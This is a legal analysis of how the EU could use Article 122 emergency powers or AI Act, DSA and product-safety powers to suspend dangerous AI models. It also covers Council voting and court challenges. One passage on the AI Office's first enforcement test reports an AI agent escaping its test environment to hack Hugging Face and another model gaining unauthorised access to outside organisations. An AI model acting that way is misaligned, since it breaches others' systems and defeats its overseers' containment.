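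By October 2026 the General Court had allowed twelve member states, the Commission and the EU's foreign-policy chief to join the case on the Council's side, over the bank's objections, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (*Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России*, 2026). The twelve include Germany, France and Poland, but not Belgium, where most of the money is held. The case is still pending.

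A ruling for the Council would make it easier to use Article 122 against other security threats with economic consequences, including attacks that use AI. If the bank won because the regulation's main aim was foreign policy, that would strengthen the objection that an AI suspension is really about public safety. A foreign AI company might also use the bank's argument if the Council suspended its model because a hostile government controlled the company. The suspension would resemble a sanction, and the governments that wanted a veto would argue that it should be treated as one.

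### How the challenges to the energy measures ended

The dispute over vetoes began before the asset ban, when Poland asked the Court of Justice in 2022 to annul the gas savings regulation. Polish deputy minister Sebastian Kaleta argued that the treaty requires unanimity for measures that significantly affect a country's choice of energy sources, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland submits complaint against EU gas plan to European Court of Justice* (2022). Hungary supported the action. Poland later withdrew it, and the Court closed the case in May 2025, as MLex's *Poland drops EU legal action backed by Hungary over gas demand-reduction rules* (2025) reports. The Court therefore never ruled on whether the Council had used the right legal basis.

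The windfall levy has produced more litigation. ExxonMobil sued the Council in December 2022 through its German and Dutch subsidiaries, arguing that only national governments may approve a tax, according to EcoWatch. The General Court first had to decide whether it could hear the case (Ocean Energy Resources, 2022). This is a serious obstacle for companies, which can usually bring a direct challenge to an EU regulation only if it affects them directly and, in most cases, individually. An AI company named in a regulation would be better placed to meet this test.

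Other energy companies challenged the national laws implementing the levy. The Court of Justice heard those cases in June 2026, and they led to the October opinion in which Rantos accepted Article 122(1) as the levy's legal basis. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, Rantos also rejected the argument that the levy needed unanimity, because that rule applies when the EU harmonises national taxes and, in his view, a temporary contribution does not do so. He found no breach of the companies' property rights or freedom to do business, partly because the levy was temporary and affected only exceptional revenue. An AI company whose main product was suspended would have a stronger complaint, since it would lose ordinary income as well.

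The revenue cap is also before the Court. In July 2026 Rantos gave an opinion in a Belgian case, listed in OGEL's *Case C-467-24* (2026), about how the cap applies to power from biomass. That question concerns the regulation's meaning, not how far Article 122 reaches.

While the levy cases remain undecided, a legal study has found that the EU could introduce another windfall tax on fossil fuel profits without giving each government a veto, according to Euronews' *EU windfall tax on fossil fuel profits legally feasible, study finds* (2026).

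An AI restriction would probably cause a different dispute. Ordinary single-market legislation, including the AI Act, already passes the Council by qualified majority, so using Article 122 for AI would not usually take a veto away from any government. Parliament would lose its legislative role, so it is more likely than an outvoted member state to bring a challenge.

### Which AI restrictions have a precedent

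Among possible restrictions on AI, a limit on its electricity use has the closest precedent. In 2022 the Council ordered every member state to cut electricity use at peak hours, and a government could have met that target by asking data centres to run fewer servers. A direct EU cap on data centres would go further, because it would single out one industry and leave governments less choice. The 1975 directives on power stations offer some support for such a cap, though they relied on national authorisation. All of these measures responded to scarce energy. None used an energy limit to slow an industry the Council considered dangerous, and none restricted the sale of chips or similar goods.

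The asset ban is the best available precedent for suspending a running service. It orders private companies to stop doing something they would otherwise have to do for a client, it took effect within days, and it has no fixed end. But it cuts off one hostile client, while suspending an AI model would cut off every customer, nearly all of them innocent. The precedent fits much better if the Council orders AI companies to refuse service only to particular attackers. A general suspension would also expose the provider to claims from its customers. The asset ban protects financial institutions only against claims from the Russian side, so an AI regulation would need a much broader clause shielding providers from claims.

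There is only a distant precedent for forbidding certain sectors to use AI. The 1975 directives restricted what power stations could burn, and the gas price ceiling would have restricted what traders could bid. In both cases the Council was trying to protect the supply or price of a product, whereas a ban on using an AI model in electricity grids or payment systems would aim to protect those sectors from the model.

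None of these measures kept a product off the market because the product itself was dangerous, so a ban on placing a new AI model on the market would have no precedent among them. The permit regulation dealt with bringing new equipment into use, but it sped up that process. Lawyers defending a market ban would have to rely on the open wording of Article 122(1) and explain why the danger could not wait for the laws the EU normally uses to take unsafe products off the market.

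## Whether an emergency measure may override ordinary AI law

Article 122(1) begins "Without prejudice to any other procedures provided for in the Treaties". One of those procedures is Article 114, the basis of the AI Act and of most EU product safety law. An AI company challenging a suspension would probably start with this wording, arguing that the EU already has laws for dangerous AI and that the Council cannot bypass them just because they are slow.

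The argument raises the questions of whether the Council may use Article 122 where another treaty article covers the same subject, and whether a measure it adopts that way may contradict the AI Act.

### What "without prejudice" means

Lawyers write "without prejudice to" when a provision leaves another rule unchanged. The phrase does not determine which rule to use when both could apply, and the commentators Mańko surveys disagree about it.

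In a study for Parliament, Chamon reads Article 122(1) as running parallel to the ordinary procedures. On this reading, the Council may adopt a measure whose "content and purpose" would normally place it under another article, provided the context makes Article 122 necessary. An order to take an AI model off the market, normally a matter of single-market law, could then be adopted under Article 122 in a crisis.

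The Council's Legal Service treats the clause as more of a last resort, and cites these opening words to argue that the Council may not use Article 122(1) to get round the normal procedures. Other authors similarly think Article 122 can replace a more specific article only when the economic situation is urgent. A few read the phrase much more narrowly, as a reference to other treaty provisions on solidarity between member states. The phrase would then not affect Article 114, and the choice between the two articles would depend on the Court's general rules for choosing a legal basis.

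The two main readings would often lead to the same result in a sudden crisis, since both require the Council to explain why the normal route is inadequate. They differ more when ordinary law applies but works badly. Suppose the Commission asks a company to withdraw a model, and the company refuses and accepts a fine. On Chamon's reading, the refusal could help justify a Council order. The Legal Service might answer that Parliament and the Council chose fines as the penalty in the AI Act, and that the Council cannot impose a harsher one alone.

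### How the Court would compare the two articles

When the Court of Justice applies its aim-and-content test, it finds an act's aim mostly in the preamble and background documents, and compares it with what the act orders. If an act has two equally important and inseparable aims, it may need two legal bases, unless the procedures for those bases are incompatible.

In the *Titanium Dioxide* case (1991), the Court dealt with a directive that fitted two treaty articles with incompatible procedures. The Council had adopted the directive, which covered industrial waste, under the environment article, which only required it to consult Parliament. The directive also evened out competition between producers, so it fitted the single-market article too, which gave Parliament more influence. The Court annulled the directive and held that the Council should have used the single-market article, partly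 because combining the two would have undermined Parliament's role. Parliament could use the same reasoning against an AI suspension with equally strong economic and safety aims, since it has no vote under Article 122(1).

Article 114 is the likely legal basis for a measure aimed mainly at safety, because the EU has no general power over public safety. The EU regulates dangerous products through its power over the single market, and Article 114 requires the Commission to propose a high level of protection in such rules. The AI Act follows this pattern. The preamble to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the Act's aims as improving the internal market and promoting trustworthy AI, while ensuring a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. A suspension meant to protect people from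 a dangerous model would have much the same purpose.

The Council could not defend an emergency measure by arguing that Article 114, the single-market article, allows only general rules. In 1994 the Court rejected a German challenge to a product safety directive and held that Article 114's predecessor can support measures against a single product. In 2014 it upheld a power, also based on Article 114, that lets the EU's securities regulator ban short selling in an emergency. Parliament and the Council could therefore give the Commission or the AI Office a similar power to suspend AI services. They have not done so, and the Council would have to explain why it was acting alone instead of proposing that they create this power.

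Its best answer would be that the same order can have different main aims in different situations. Suspending a model because it is unsafe is product regulation, but suspending it because attackers are using it to keep the payment system down is a response to an economic emergency. This argument is strong in the cyberattack case but weak in the warning case, where safety is the obvious reason for acting.

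If the Court accepted Article 122 as the legal basis, the measure could probably depart from the AI Act for as long as it lasted, because the two would have equal legal rank. The Council relied on this in 2022, when its permit regulation changed how authorities applied EU environmental law and Regulation 2022/1854 let governments set electricity prices below cost despite the EU's normal rules on price regulation. Both made temporary exceptions and left the underlying laws in place. A Council regulation that permanently rewrote the AI Act would be much harder to defend.

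### What ordinary law already allows

How much room this leaves for Article 122 depends on what ordinary law can do. Four EU laws contain powers that the Commission or national authorities could use against a dangerous AI product:

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Speed | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 93: general-purpose models | A restriction is "necessary and appropriate" | Commission | No deadline | No limit stated |
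| AI Act, Articles 75 and 75a: systems built on the provider's own model | Breach of the Act | AI Office | No general deadline; must first notify national authorities of a ban | No limit stated |
| AI Act, Articles 79 to 81: other systems | Risk to health, safety or rights, together with a breach | National authority; Commission settles disputes | Up to 15 working days to correct; up to six months to settle a dispute | No limit stated |
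| AI Act, Article 82: high-risk systems that comply | Risk remains despite compliance | National authority; Commission reviews | Period set by the authority | No limit stated |
| Digital Services Act, Article 36 | Serious threat to public security or health in much of the EU | Commission, if national regulators recommend it | No deadline | Three months, plus up to three more |
| General Product Safety Regulation, Article 28 | Serious risk to consumers that other procedures cannot handle | Commission | Immediate in urgent cases | Six months for an urgent act |
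| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 56 | Significant cybersecurity risk that national authorities have not dealt with | Commission | After an evaluation and consultation | No limit stated |

### The AI Act's power over models

The AI Act distinguishes between models, such as GPT-6 Astra, and systems, such as a chatbot or agent that runs on that model. The AI Office, a European Commission department, supervises the companies that develop general-purpose AI models. Developers of the most advanced models have extra duties because these models may pose "systemic risks", including large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control. The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

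Under the main power, set out in the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider restrict the availability of a model, withdraw it or recall it. In the Act's definitions for AI systems, withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers products that customers already have. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter.

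This power is stronger than the word "request" suggests. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine, and Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in September 2026 that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. But a fine does not take a model offline, so a company that expected to earn more than the fine, or to win in court, could keep the service running in the meantime.

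It is also unclear how much evidence the Commission needs to restrict or recall a model. Before it can request measures that reduce a risk, it must have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". Article 93 does not repeat this condition for a restriction or recall, so the Commission could argue that it may act on other evidence, such as a government institute's test results. The provider would reply that a harsher measure should not require less evidence. The provider would also have a right to be heard first, normally with at least ten working days to respond, though authorities can skip the hearing if the matter is too urgent.

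Article 93 would suit the warning case better than Article 122 does, because the Commission would not have to show economic damage. But the power covers only the developer, so the Commission could not use it to tell electricity companies to stop using a model that remains on sale. It also does little about copies that other people already hold. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, notes that Italy banned the Chinese developer DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, but anyone could still download the model's weights. CEPS suggests imposing duties on the websites that distribute such files.

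### Its powers over AI systems

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, gave the AI Office a second set of powers in July 2026. When a company offers a system built on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office is now the only authority that supervises that system under the Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes this as a move towards central enforcement. Under the adopted text from the Council of the European Union, the AI Office has all the powers of a national market surveillance authority, the kind of body that removes unsafe products from sale. It can prohibit a system or order its recall. The Commission can therefore order a company to shut down its chatbot, even though it can only "request" the withdrawal of the underlying model.

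National authorities remain responsible for most other systems, including those used in critical infrastructure such as electricity grids. According to the European Commission's *Article 79*, an authority that has reason to think a system is dangerous must check whether it complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the company has at most 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall it. If the company fails to act, the authority provisionally bans the system in its own country. Article 80 adds a check on providers that wrongly classify their systems as not high-risk.

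A national ban can spread to the rest of the EU, but slowly. Other member states have three months to object. If one does, or if the Commission thinks the ban breaches EU law, the Commission has six months from the original notification to decide whether the ban is justified. If it is, all member states must restrict the system, as the European Commission's *Article 81* explains. For practices that the Act prohibits, these periods are 30 and 60 days.

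The European Commission's *Article 82* allows national authorities to demand corrective measures even when a dangerous system complies with every rule, but only if the system is "high-risk", a category that includes AI used in hiring, policing and medical devices. Authorities must act faster after a serious incident involving one of these systems, within seven days of receiving a report, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*.

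These procedures have a large gap. The Act's preamble, reproduced by Springlex (2024), limits the risk procedure to high-risk systems, prohibited systems and systems that breach the transparency rules. A general coding agent that proves very good at hacking power companies may belong to none of these groups. Authorities also cannot rely much on the high-risk rules yet, because the Digital Omnibus has postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest.

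### Platforms, consumer products and cybersecurity

Article 36 of the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, is the only one of these powers written explicitly for a "crisis". The Commission can require very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess whether their services contribute to a serious threat and to take measures against it. The company chooses the measures, so the Commission cannot use this power to order a shutdown. Article 36 may cover some AI services, because the Digital Omnibus mentions AI systems that "constitute" a very large platform or search engine. It would not cover a model that a few thousand companies use through a programming interface, however dangerous the model was.

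The General Product Safety Regulation comes closer to a general halt. Under Article 28, the Commission can prohibit or suspend a whole category of products across the EU, and in an emergency the ban can apply before the usual committee of national representatives has voted. The Commission used an earlier version of this power in 2009, after an anti-mould chemical in sofas and shoes caused painful skin reactions. It required every member state to ban products containing the chemical, whoever made them, and repeatedly extended the ban until permanent chemicals law replaced it in 2012.

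Applying Article 28 to AI would be difficult, though. The regulation protects consumers, so it does not cover a tool sold only to businesses, and it is debatable whether an online AI service counts as an "item" under it. The AI Act's preamble calls the regulation a "safety net" for AI systems related to products that are not high-risk, a description that fits a talking toy better than a hosted model. The danger must also be to consumers' health and safety, so a model that could paralyse interbank payments might not qualify.

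The Cyber Resilience Act sets security standards for hardware and software. It normally leaves enforcement to national authorities, but in exceptional circumstances the Commission can order a product withdrawn or recalled across the EU. Its main obligations do not apply until December 2027, and even then it will cover many online services only where they support a product's functions. It also mainly addresses products that attackers can break into, and an AI model that helps them break into other products may itself be secure.

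### The dispute over Mythos

Events in 2026 gave some indication of how the AI Act works under pressure. In April the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that it said could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic initially shared it only with selected organisations so that they could fix their systems first. European officials also wanted access, to find out what the model could do to European infrastructure.

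The Commission had no enforcement powers yet. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that AI Office director Lucilla Sioli confirmed at a parliamentary hearing in May that talks with Anthropic had not produced access. Anthropic declined to attend Parliament's discussion, citing short notice. Regnier said the Commission would ensure it got access "if needed" once its powers began in August. Some AI Office officials reportedly thought their office lacked the staff and authority to handle a major crisis.

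Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the Commission around the end of May that it would give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model. The two sides then spent months negotiating the terms, and a US order in June temporarily took the model offline. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, five months after the original announcement. ENISA could use the model only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

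The Commission could not compel anyone until August, so the AI Act is not to blame for the whole delay. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached ENISA within about a week of its release in September, so the process can be quick when a company cooperates. But both arrangements appear to have been voluntary, and the Commission has not said whether its new powers influenced Anthropic. If obtaining a model takes months, the Commission may not have the evidence for a restriction when it needs it. Draft procedural rules would let the Commission inspect source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

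Mythos also raised doubts about the Act's reach. The Act applies to foreign providers only if they place a model on the EU market or their system's output is used in the EU. The law firm CMS's analysis, *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, finds it unclear whether this covers a model that is blocked in the EU but used to hack systems there. A deployment restriction under Article 122 would not help much either, because there would be no European service to suspend.

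A test case followed in the autumn, when the new powers were in force. During the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, while an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Constantin takes the companies' names from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers such testing. CMS notes that the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could reply that a test became a real-world one when the agent got out.

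By mid-October, the AI Office was still gathering information about two incidents from the summer. That pace is reasonable for an investigation that may end in a fine, and neither incident called for shutting down a service across Europe, but it would be a serious problem in a faster crisis. The office has limited capacity to work on several models at once, with about 40 of its 140 staff working on AI safety in June, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

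### Whether these powers make Article 122 unavailable

The case against using Article 122 is strongest for a single hosted model from a known company. The Commission can request the model's withdrawal under Article 93, and the AI Office can prohibit the company's own chatbot or agent. Under the Legal Service's test, the Council must show that ordinary EU measures cannot deal with the situation. It would struggle to show this if the Commission had not tried them, and a court might be unsympathetic if the only reason was a staff shortage at the AI Office, which the EU could fix with more funding.

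New legislation does not always take years, either. In March 2020, Parliament and the Council adopted the first regulation redirecting EU funds to the pandemic response 17 days after the Commission proposed it. They could presumably pass a short law suspending a dangerous AI service just as quickly if they agreed on it. Disagreement in Parliament would not itself be an emergency that entitles the Council to act without Parliament.

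The opposing argument, that the AI Act works company by company and was never meant for a general halt, is only partly convincing. A handful of companies develop the most advanced models, and the Commission could send all of them similar requests on the same day. But each request would need its own reasons, each company could give a different answer, and those that refused would gain customers from those that complied. The problem is much worse if hundreds of hosting firms offer copies of a model whose weights are public. A single Council regulation could apply to all of them, known or unknown, from the day it took effect.

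Some restrictions have no equivalent in ordinary law. None of the powers in the table would let the Commission ration an AI service after a foreign supplier had cut it off, so the AI Act is hardly an objection to using Article 122 in that case. The same goes for a temporary ban on all use of general-purpose AI in payment systems. National authorities could act against particular systems that broke the rules, but they could not forbid banks from using a lawful product just because the sector was under attack.

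Combining the two routes would be easier to defend than either a ban based only on Article 122 or complete reliance on the AI Act. The Commission would immediately send requests under Article 93 and propose a short Council regulation for whatever they could not cover. It would also propose a law under Article 114 to take over from the regulation. This resembles the stopgap that the Court accepted in *Balkan-Import*. The combination would also give the Council evidence that it was filling a gap and not trying to replace Parliament.

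### What has to be temporary

Lawyers disagree about what exactly must be temporary when the Council adopts a stopgap measure. The Council's Legal Service says the measure itself must be temporary, because using Article 122(1) to regulate a matter permanently would encroach on the treaty articles meant for that purpose.

Chamon is wary of treating this as a general rule. The Council has adopted two permanent frameworks under Article 122(1), the medical supplies regulation and a 2016 regulation on emergency aid within the EU. Lawyers who defend such frameworks, which lie dormant until activated, say the time limit need only apply to each activation. Others think permanent mechanisms stretch Article 122 too far, an objection they raised against the pandemic recovery fund.

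The cautious approach is therefore to give any actual suspension of an AI service an end date, whether it stands alone or is made under a framework. The Council might prefer to copy the ban on moving Russian central bank assets, which lasts until certain conditions are met, and suspend a model "until the provider has shown that it is safe". But nobody may know how to prove that about a very capable model, so the suspension could easily become permanent. Copying the asset ban is also risky because the General Court has not yet ruled on it.

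The requirement that emergency measures be temporary suits AI less well than it suited energy. Gas prices fell, which removed the reason for the price ceiling. A model that can help someone attack a power grid in January will still be able to do so in July, unless its developer has added safeguards or grid operators have fixed the weaknesses it exploits. A six-month suspension makes sense if someone uses the time for that work, or if Parliament and the Council use it to pass a permanent law. Otherwise the Council would face the same danger when the suspension expired and would be tempted to renew it. The Council extended several of the 2022 energy measures, and no court has said how many renewals turn a temporary measure into a permanent one.

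## Who decides: the Commission, the Council's vote, Parliament and the Court

Extending an AI suspension under Article 122 would normally take the same steps as adopting one. The Commission would make a proposal, and national governments would vote on it in the Council. Parliament has no part in either step, and the courts become involved only if someone sues.

### The Commission's proposal

The Council cannot act under Article 122 until the Commission sends it a proposal. Governments can ask for one, as their leaders in the European Council did in October 2022, when they called for emergency measures to speed up permits for renewable energy. The Commission proposed a regulation on 9 November and the Council adopted it on 22 December, according to a judgment of the General Court (2025). The Commission may refuse such a request but must explain why.

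In an AI crisis, the Commission would be well placed to write a proposal, because its AI Office would probably hold much of the evidence. But it might hesitate, because it would have to argue that its powers under the AI Act were not enough, which would be awkward if it had not used them.

The Commission also has considerable control over the text. Under Article 293 of the treaty, the Council can adopt a Commission proposal unchanged by qualified majority, but can amend it only unanimously. If the Commission proposed suspending a model completely and 26 governments wanted to exempt hospitals, the one remaining government could block the exemption unless the Commission agreed to it. In practice, the Commission usually changes its proposal to one that a qualified majority will accept. If it refuses and the governments cannot agree unanimously on an amendment, they must either adopt the proposal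 unchanged or reject it.

### Which governments could pass or block a restriction

An AI restriction would need the votes of 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. To stop a few large countries from blocking everything, a proposal also passes if fewer than four states vote against it, whatever their population, according to the Council of the European Union's guide to the voting rules, *Qualified majority*.

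The coalitions below are hypothetical. The percentages use the official population figures for 2026, from the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025).

| Voting for the restriction | States | Population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Netherlands, Belgium, Portugal, Austria, Denmark, Finland, Slovenia, Latvia, Estonia, Luxembourg, Cyprus | 15 | 72.9% | Passes |
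| The same group without Cyprus | 14 | 72.7% | Fails: too few states |
| The same group with Poland instead of Germany | 15 | 62.7% | Fails: too little population |
| The 14 largest states | 14 | 90.4% | Fails: too few states |
| All except Germany, France and Italy | 24 | 53.2% | Passes: only three states against |
| All except Germany, France, Italy and Ireland | 23 | 52.0% | Fails: four states with 48% of the population against |

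The last coalition is plausible. In late 2023, during the negotiations on the AI Act, Germany, France and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for the models behind products such as ChatGPT and suggested a code of conduct instead. If they took the same view of an emergency restriction, they could block it with the support of just one more government, even one as small as Malta's. Ireland is a likelier candidate because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there.

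An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. This could matter a lot in the warning case, where the evidence would be technical and perhaps secret. A government that found the evidence plausible but wanted more time might abstain, and enough abstentions would defeat the proposal even if no government voted against it.

Passing anything is fairly hard under these rules. Only 13.2% of the possible combinations of states would win a vote, according to *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union* (2026), a mathematical study of the system. That figure treats every combination as equally likely, but governments tend to look for agreement, particularly in a crisis. The Council passed the ban on moving Russian central bank assets with 25 votes, and a cyberattack that cut off power in several countries might well produce a similar majority.

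### What Parliament can do beforehand

Article 122(1) does not even require the Council to tell Parliament what it has decided, though under paragraph 2 the Council's president must inform Parliament of any financial assistance. Mańko describes two ways Parliament has tried to make up for this.

In December 2020 Parliament, the Council and the Commission signed a joint declaration on proposals under Article 122 that could have "appreciable implications" for the EU budget. The Commission has to estimate the cost of each proposal. If the cost is large enough, Parliament or the Council can call for a joint committee, where the two try to agree on a common view within two months, or sooner if the matter is urgent. The declaration is not binding, though the treaties oblige the institutions to cooperate sincerely. It would rarely apply to an AI restriction, because companies and their customers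 would bear most of the cost, but it could apply if the EU compensated them.

Parliament also added Rule 138 to its Rules of Procedure in July 2024. When the Commission plans to use Article 122, Parliament's president invites the Commission's president to explain why, preferably before the Commission adopts the proposal. A debate may follow. Parliament's legal affairs committee then checks whether Article 122 is the right legal basis, and can start the process for bringing a court case if it thinks it is not. Once the measure has been in force for at least three months, Parliament invites the responsible commissioner to report on whether it is still necessary.

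Rule 138 binds Parliament, not the Commission, so a court would not annul a measure just because the Commission ignored the invitation. Timing would also be a problem with AI, since a three-month suspension could end before the first report was due. Parliament does get a public explanation, which it could later use in court, and the Council gets an early warning that a lawsuit may follow. Parliament can also dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, but few members would want to do that during an emergency.

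### The dispute over SAFE

SAFE, the 2025 programme of defence loans, was the first proposal under Article 122 after Parliament adopted Rule 138. It lets member states borrow up to €150 billion through the EU to buy military equipment, usually together. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in early March 2025 that she was willing to use Article 122 to save time. The main groups in Parliament accepted this at first, according to Eunews (2025), but later that month members from across the parties, including von der Leyen's own, warned her not to sideline them.

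The Commission proposed SAFE on 19 March. In April, Parliament's legal affairs committee unanimously concluded that Article 122 was the wrong legal basis (Agence Europe, *European Parliament’s Committee on Legal Affairs considers use of Article 122 inappropriate*). Parliament's lawyers had advised that the situation did not meet the threshold for emergency powers, according to the European Business Review. Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, then asked von der Leyen to "re-examine" the choice (Agence Europe, *Parliament firmly opposed to choice of legal basis for SAFE budget instrument*).

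The budget procedure went ahead in the meantime, with meetings on 8 April and 21 May. According to the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*, Parliament's delegation pointed out that the EU budget would have to guarantee the loans for decades, because countries start repaying the principal only in 2036. The governments' ambassadors provisionally agreed on the text on 21 May, and the Council adopted the regulation on 27 May.

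In June the legal affairs committee voted twenty to none, with three abstentions, to recommend going to court (Eunews (2025)). Parliament announced the lawsuit, Case C-560/25, on 20 August. The Council's lawyers summarise Parliament's two arguments in *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union* (Council of the European Union (2025)). Parliament argues that SAFE belongs under Article 173, the article on industry, which would have given Parliament a vote. It also argues that the Council did not properly explain why it chose Article 122.

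Parliament has some good arguments for both. The loans can run for 45 years, which is hard to reconcile with the Legal Service's view that measures under Article 122(1) must be temporary. Mańko also pointed out that the Commission did not specify in its proposal which paragraph of Article 122 it was relying on, although the two paragraphs have different conditions.

The Commission answers that Article 122 is the "sole and appropriate legal basis". Its proposal referred to the "current exceptional security context" and the urgent need for very large investment. It can also point out that a much smaller defence industry programme, worth €1.5 billion, took from March 2024 to December 2025 to pass through Parliament and the Council under the ordinary legislative procedure. Lending money to governments is also a more natural form of solidarity between member states than any order to an AI company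 would be. Finabel (2026), a Brussels centre that works on cooperation between European armies, calls the case a test of the limits of the EU's "emergency constitution".

The claim of urgency would be more convincing if the loans had come sooner. The Commission approved its first eight loan proposals in January 2026, ten months after proposing the programme. This delay does not prove that speed was unnecessary, because factories need early notice of large orders, but Parliament has passed urgent laws in much less than ten months.

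Parliament never objected to the loans themselves, and asked the Court to keep the regulation in effect even if it annuls it. The Court can do this when a sudden gap in the law would cause harm. Some members were still worried about the projects. Gomart, Bellamy and colleagues (2025) asked the Commission in *Legal certainty of the Security Action for Europe instrument* how it would protect them, and whether it planned to use Article 122 for defence again. Defence commissioner Andrius Kubilius told another member in 2026 that a defeat would not automatically stop the programme. Bonini (2026) reports in *Kubilius* that the regulation would stay in effect until Parliament and the Council replaced it with an ordinary law.

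By early December 2026, neither an Advocate General's opinion nor a judgment seems to have appeared. Lending has continued in the meantime, and in late October the EU approved a €5.4 billion loan for Hungary (Euronews, *Brussels approves Hungary’s €5.4bn defence loan*, 2026). Governments have been arguing about a successor to SAFE since at least June (Euronews, *The path to SAFE II*, 2026).

The reasons the Court gives will matter more for AI than the result. If it annuls SAFE because the programme's content belongs to industrial policy, Parliament could similarly argue that suspending an unsafe AI model belongs to product law. If it finds only that the Council gave inadequate reasons, the Council can write a better preamble next time. A victory for the Council would give an AI restriction only limited support, because the Court could rely on SAFE being financial help for states.

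The SAFE case also suggests that Parliament would sue over an AI suspension even if it agreed with the measure. It might again ask the Court to keep the measure in effect until a proper law replaced it. If the Court annulled the suspension but granted that request, the AI company would still have to obey it.

### Who could challenge an AI restriction

Member states, Parliament and the Commission can ask the EU courts to annul a Council measure without showing that it affects them. An outvoted government could therefore challenge an AI restriction on any legal ground. A few other bodies, including the European Central Bank, may sue only to protect their own powers.

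Companies and individuals have a harder time bringing a case. If an act is not addressed to them, they must show that it concerns them directly and individually, or only directly if it is a "regulatory act" that needs no implementing measures, according to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2023). An act concerns them directly if it changes their legal position and leaves no discretion to whoever applies it, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023). The press release covers a case in which a single member of Parliament tried to defend Parliament's powers against a Commission regulation. The General Court dismissed the case as inadmissible, so a member who disliked an AI restriction would need to persuade Parliament as a whole to sue.

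The regulatory-act route looks promising for AI companies. The Court held in *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami* (2013) that this route covers general acts other than legislative ones, and a measure under Article 122 is formally non-legislative. If a Council regulation simply prohibited the supply of certain models, a provider of one of them could probably challenge the regulation without being named in it. A hospital that used the model would be in a weaker position, because it would lose a service without any change in its own legal duties. It could sue more easily if the regulation forbade it to use the model.

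A November 2025 judgment of the General Court complicates this a little. Swedish associations had asked the Council to review its 2022 regulation on renewable energy permits, using a procedure that lets environmental groups contest "administrative acts". The Council refused, and the Court upheld the refusal because the Council had acted in a "legislative capacity": it had weighed conflicting political interests and departed from existing directives without needing authorisation from any other law. If such measures counted as legislation for every purpose, companies would lose the easier route. But the Court was interpreting only the rules on environmental review, and it accepted that the regulation was not a legislative act in the treaty's sense.

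The same judgment would help the Council defend an AI restriction in other respects. The General Court found that the permit regulation did not rank below the directives it departed from, which supports the view that an Article 122 measure could temporarily depart from the AI Act. The court also confirmed that the Council can leave implementation to the Commission. The Council could therefore prohibit models with certain dangerous abilities and let the Commission decide which models have them, as long as the Council made the essential political choices itself.

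Companies that can't sue directly can go to a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice whether the EU measure is valid. A company that clearly could have challenged the measure directly can't use this route after missing the deadline. The windfall levy reached the Court through a national court. National courts have also asked what the 2022 energy rules mean, and the Court had answered two such requests by March 2026, according to Vovk, including one about an Italian price cap that was stricter than the EU's.

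### Whether a judgment would come in time

A direct challenge must reach the court within two months of the measure's publication, but procedural rules add 14 days at the start and 10 at the end. SAFE appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 28 May 2025, so Parliament had until 21 August to sue and announced its lawsuit the day before.

A judgment takes much longer. When ExxonMobil sued over the windfall levy in 2022, it also argued that a tax on profits would not relieve any shortage and would take effect too late to justify emergency powers (Offshore Energy, *While ExxonMobil takes legal action, European Commission claims oil & gas windfall*). By February 2023, at least four such cases were before the General Court (MLex, *Emergency energy-pricing measure faces fresh challenge at EU court*, 2023). More than four years after the Council adopted the levy, the Court of Justice has still not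 ruled on whether it could be based on Article 122.

The Court can choose to decide faster. In 2012 it decided *Pringle* in just under four months, when the future of the euro countries' bailout fund depended on the answer. Even at that speed, a three-month AI suspension would have expired before the judgment.

A lawsuit does not pause the measure, so an AI company would have to ask for interim relief, a temporary order while the case continues. The president of the court usually decides such requests. The company must have a reasonable legal case and show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and its interest in relief must outweigh the opposing interests.

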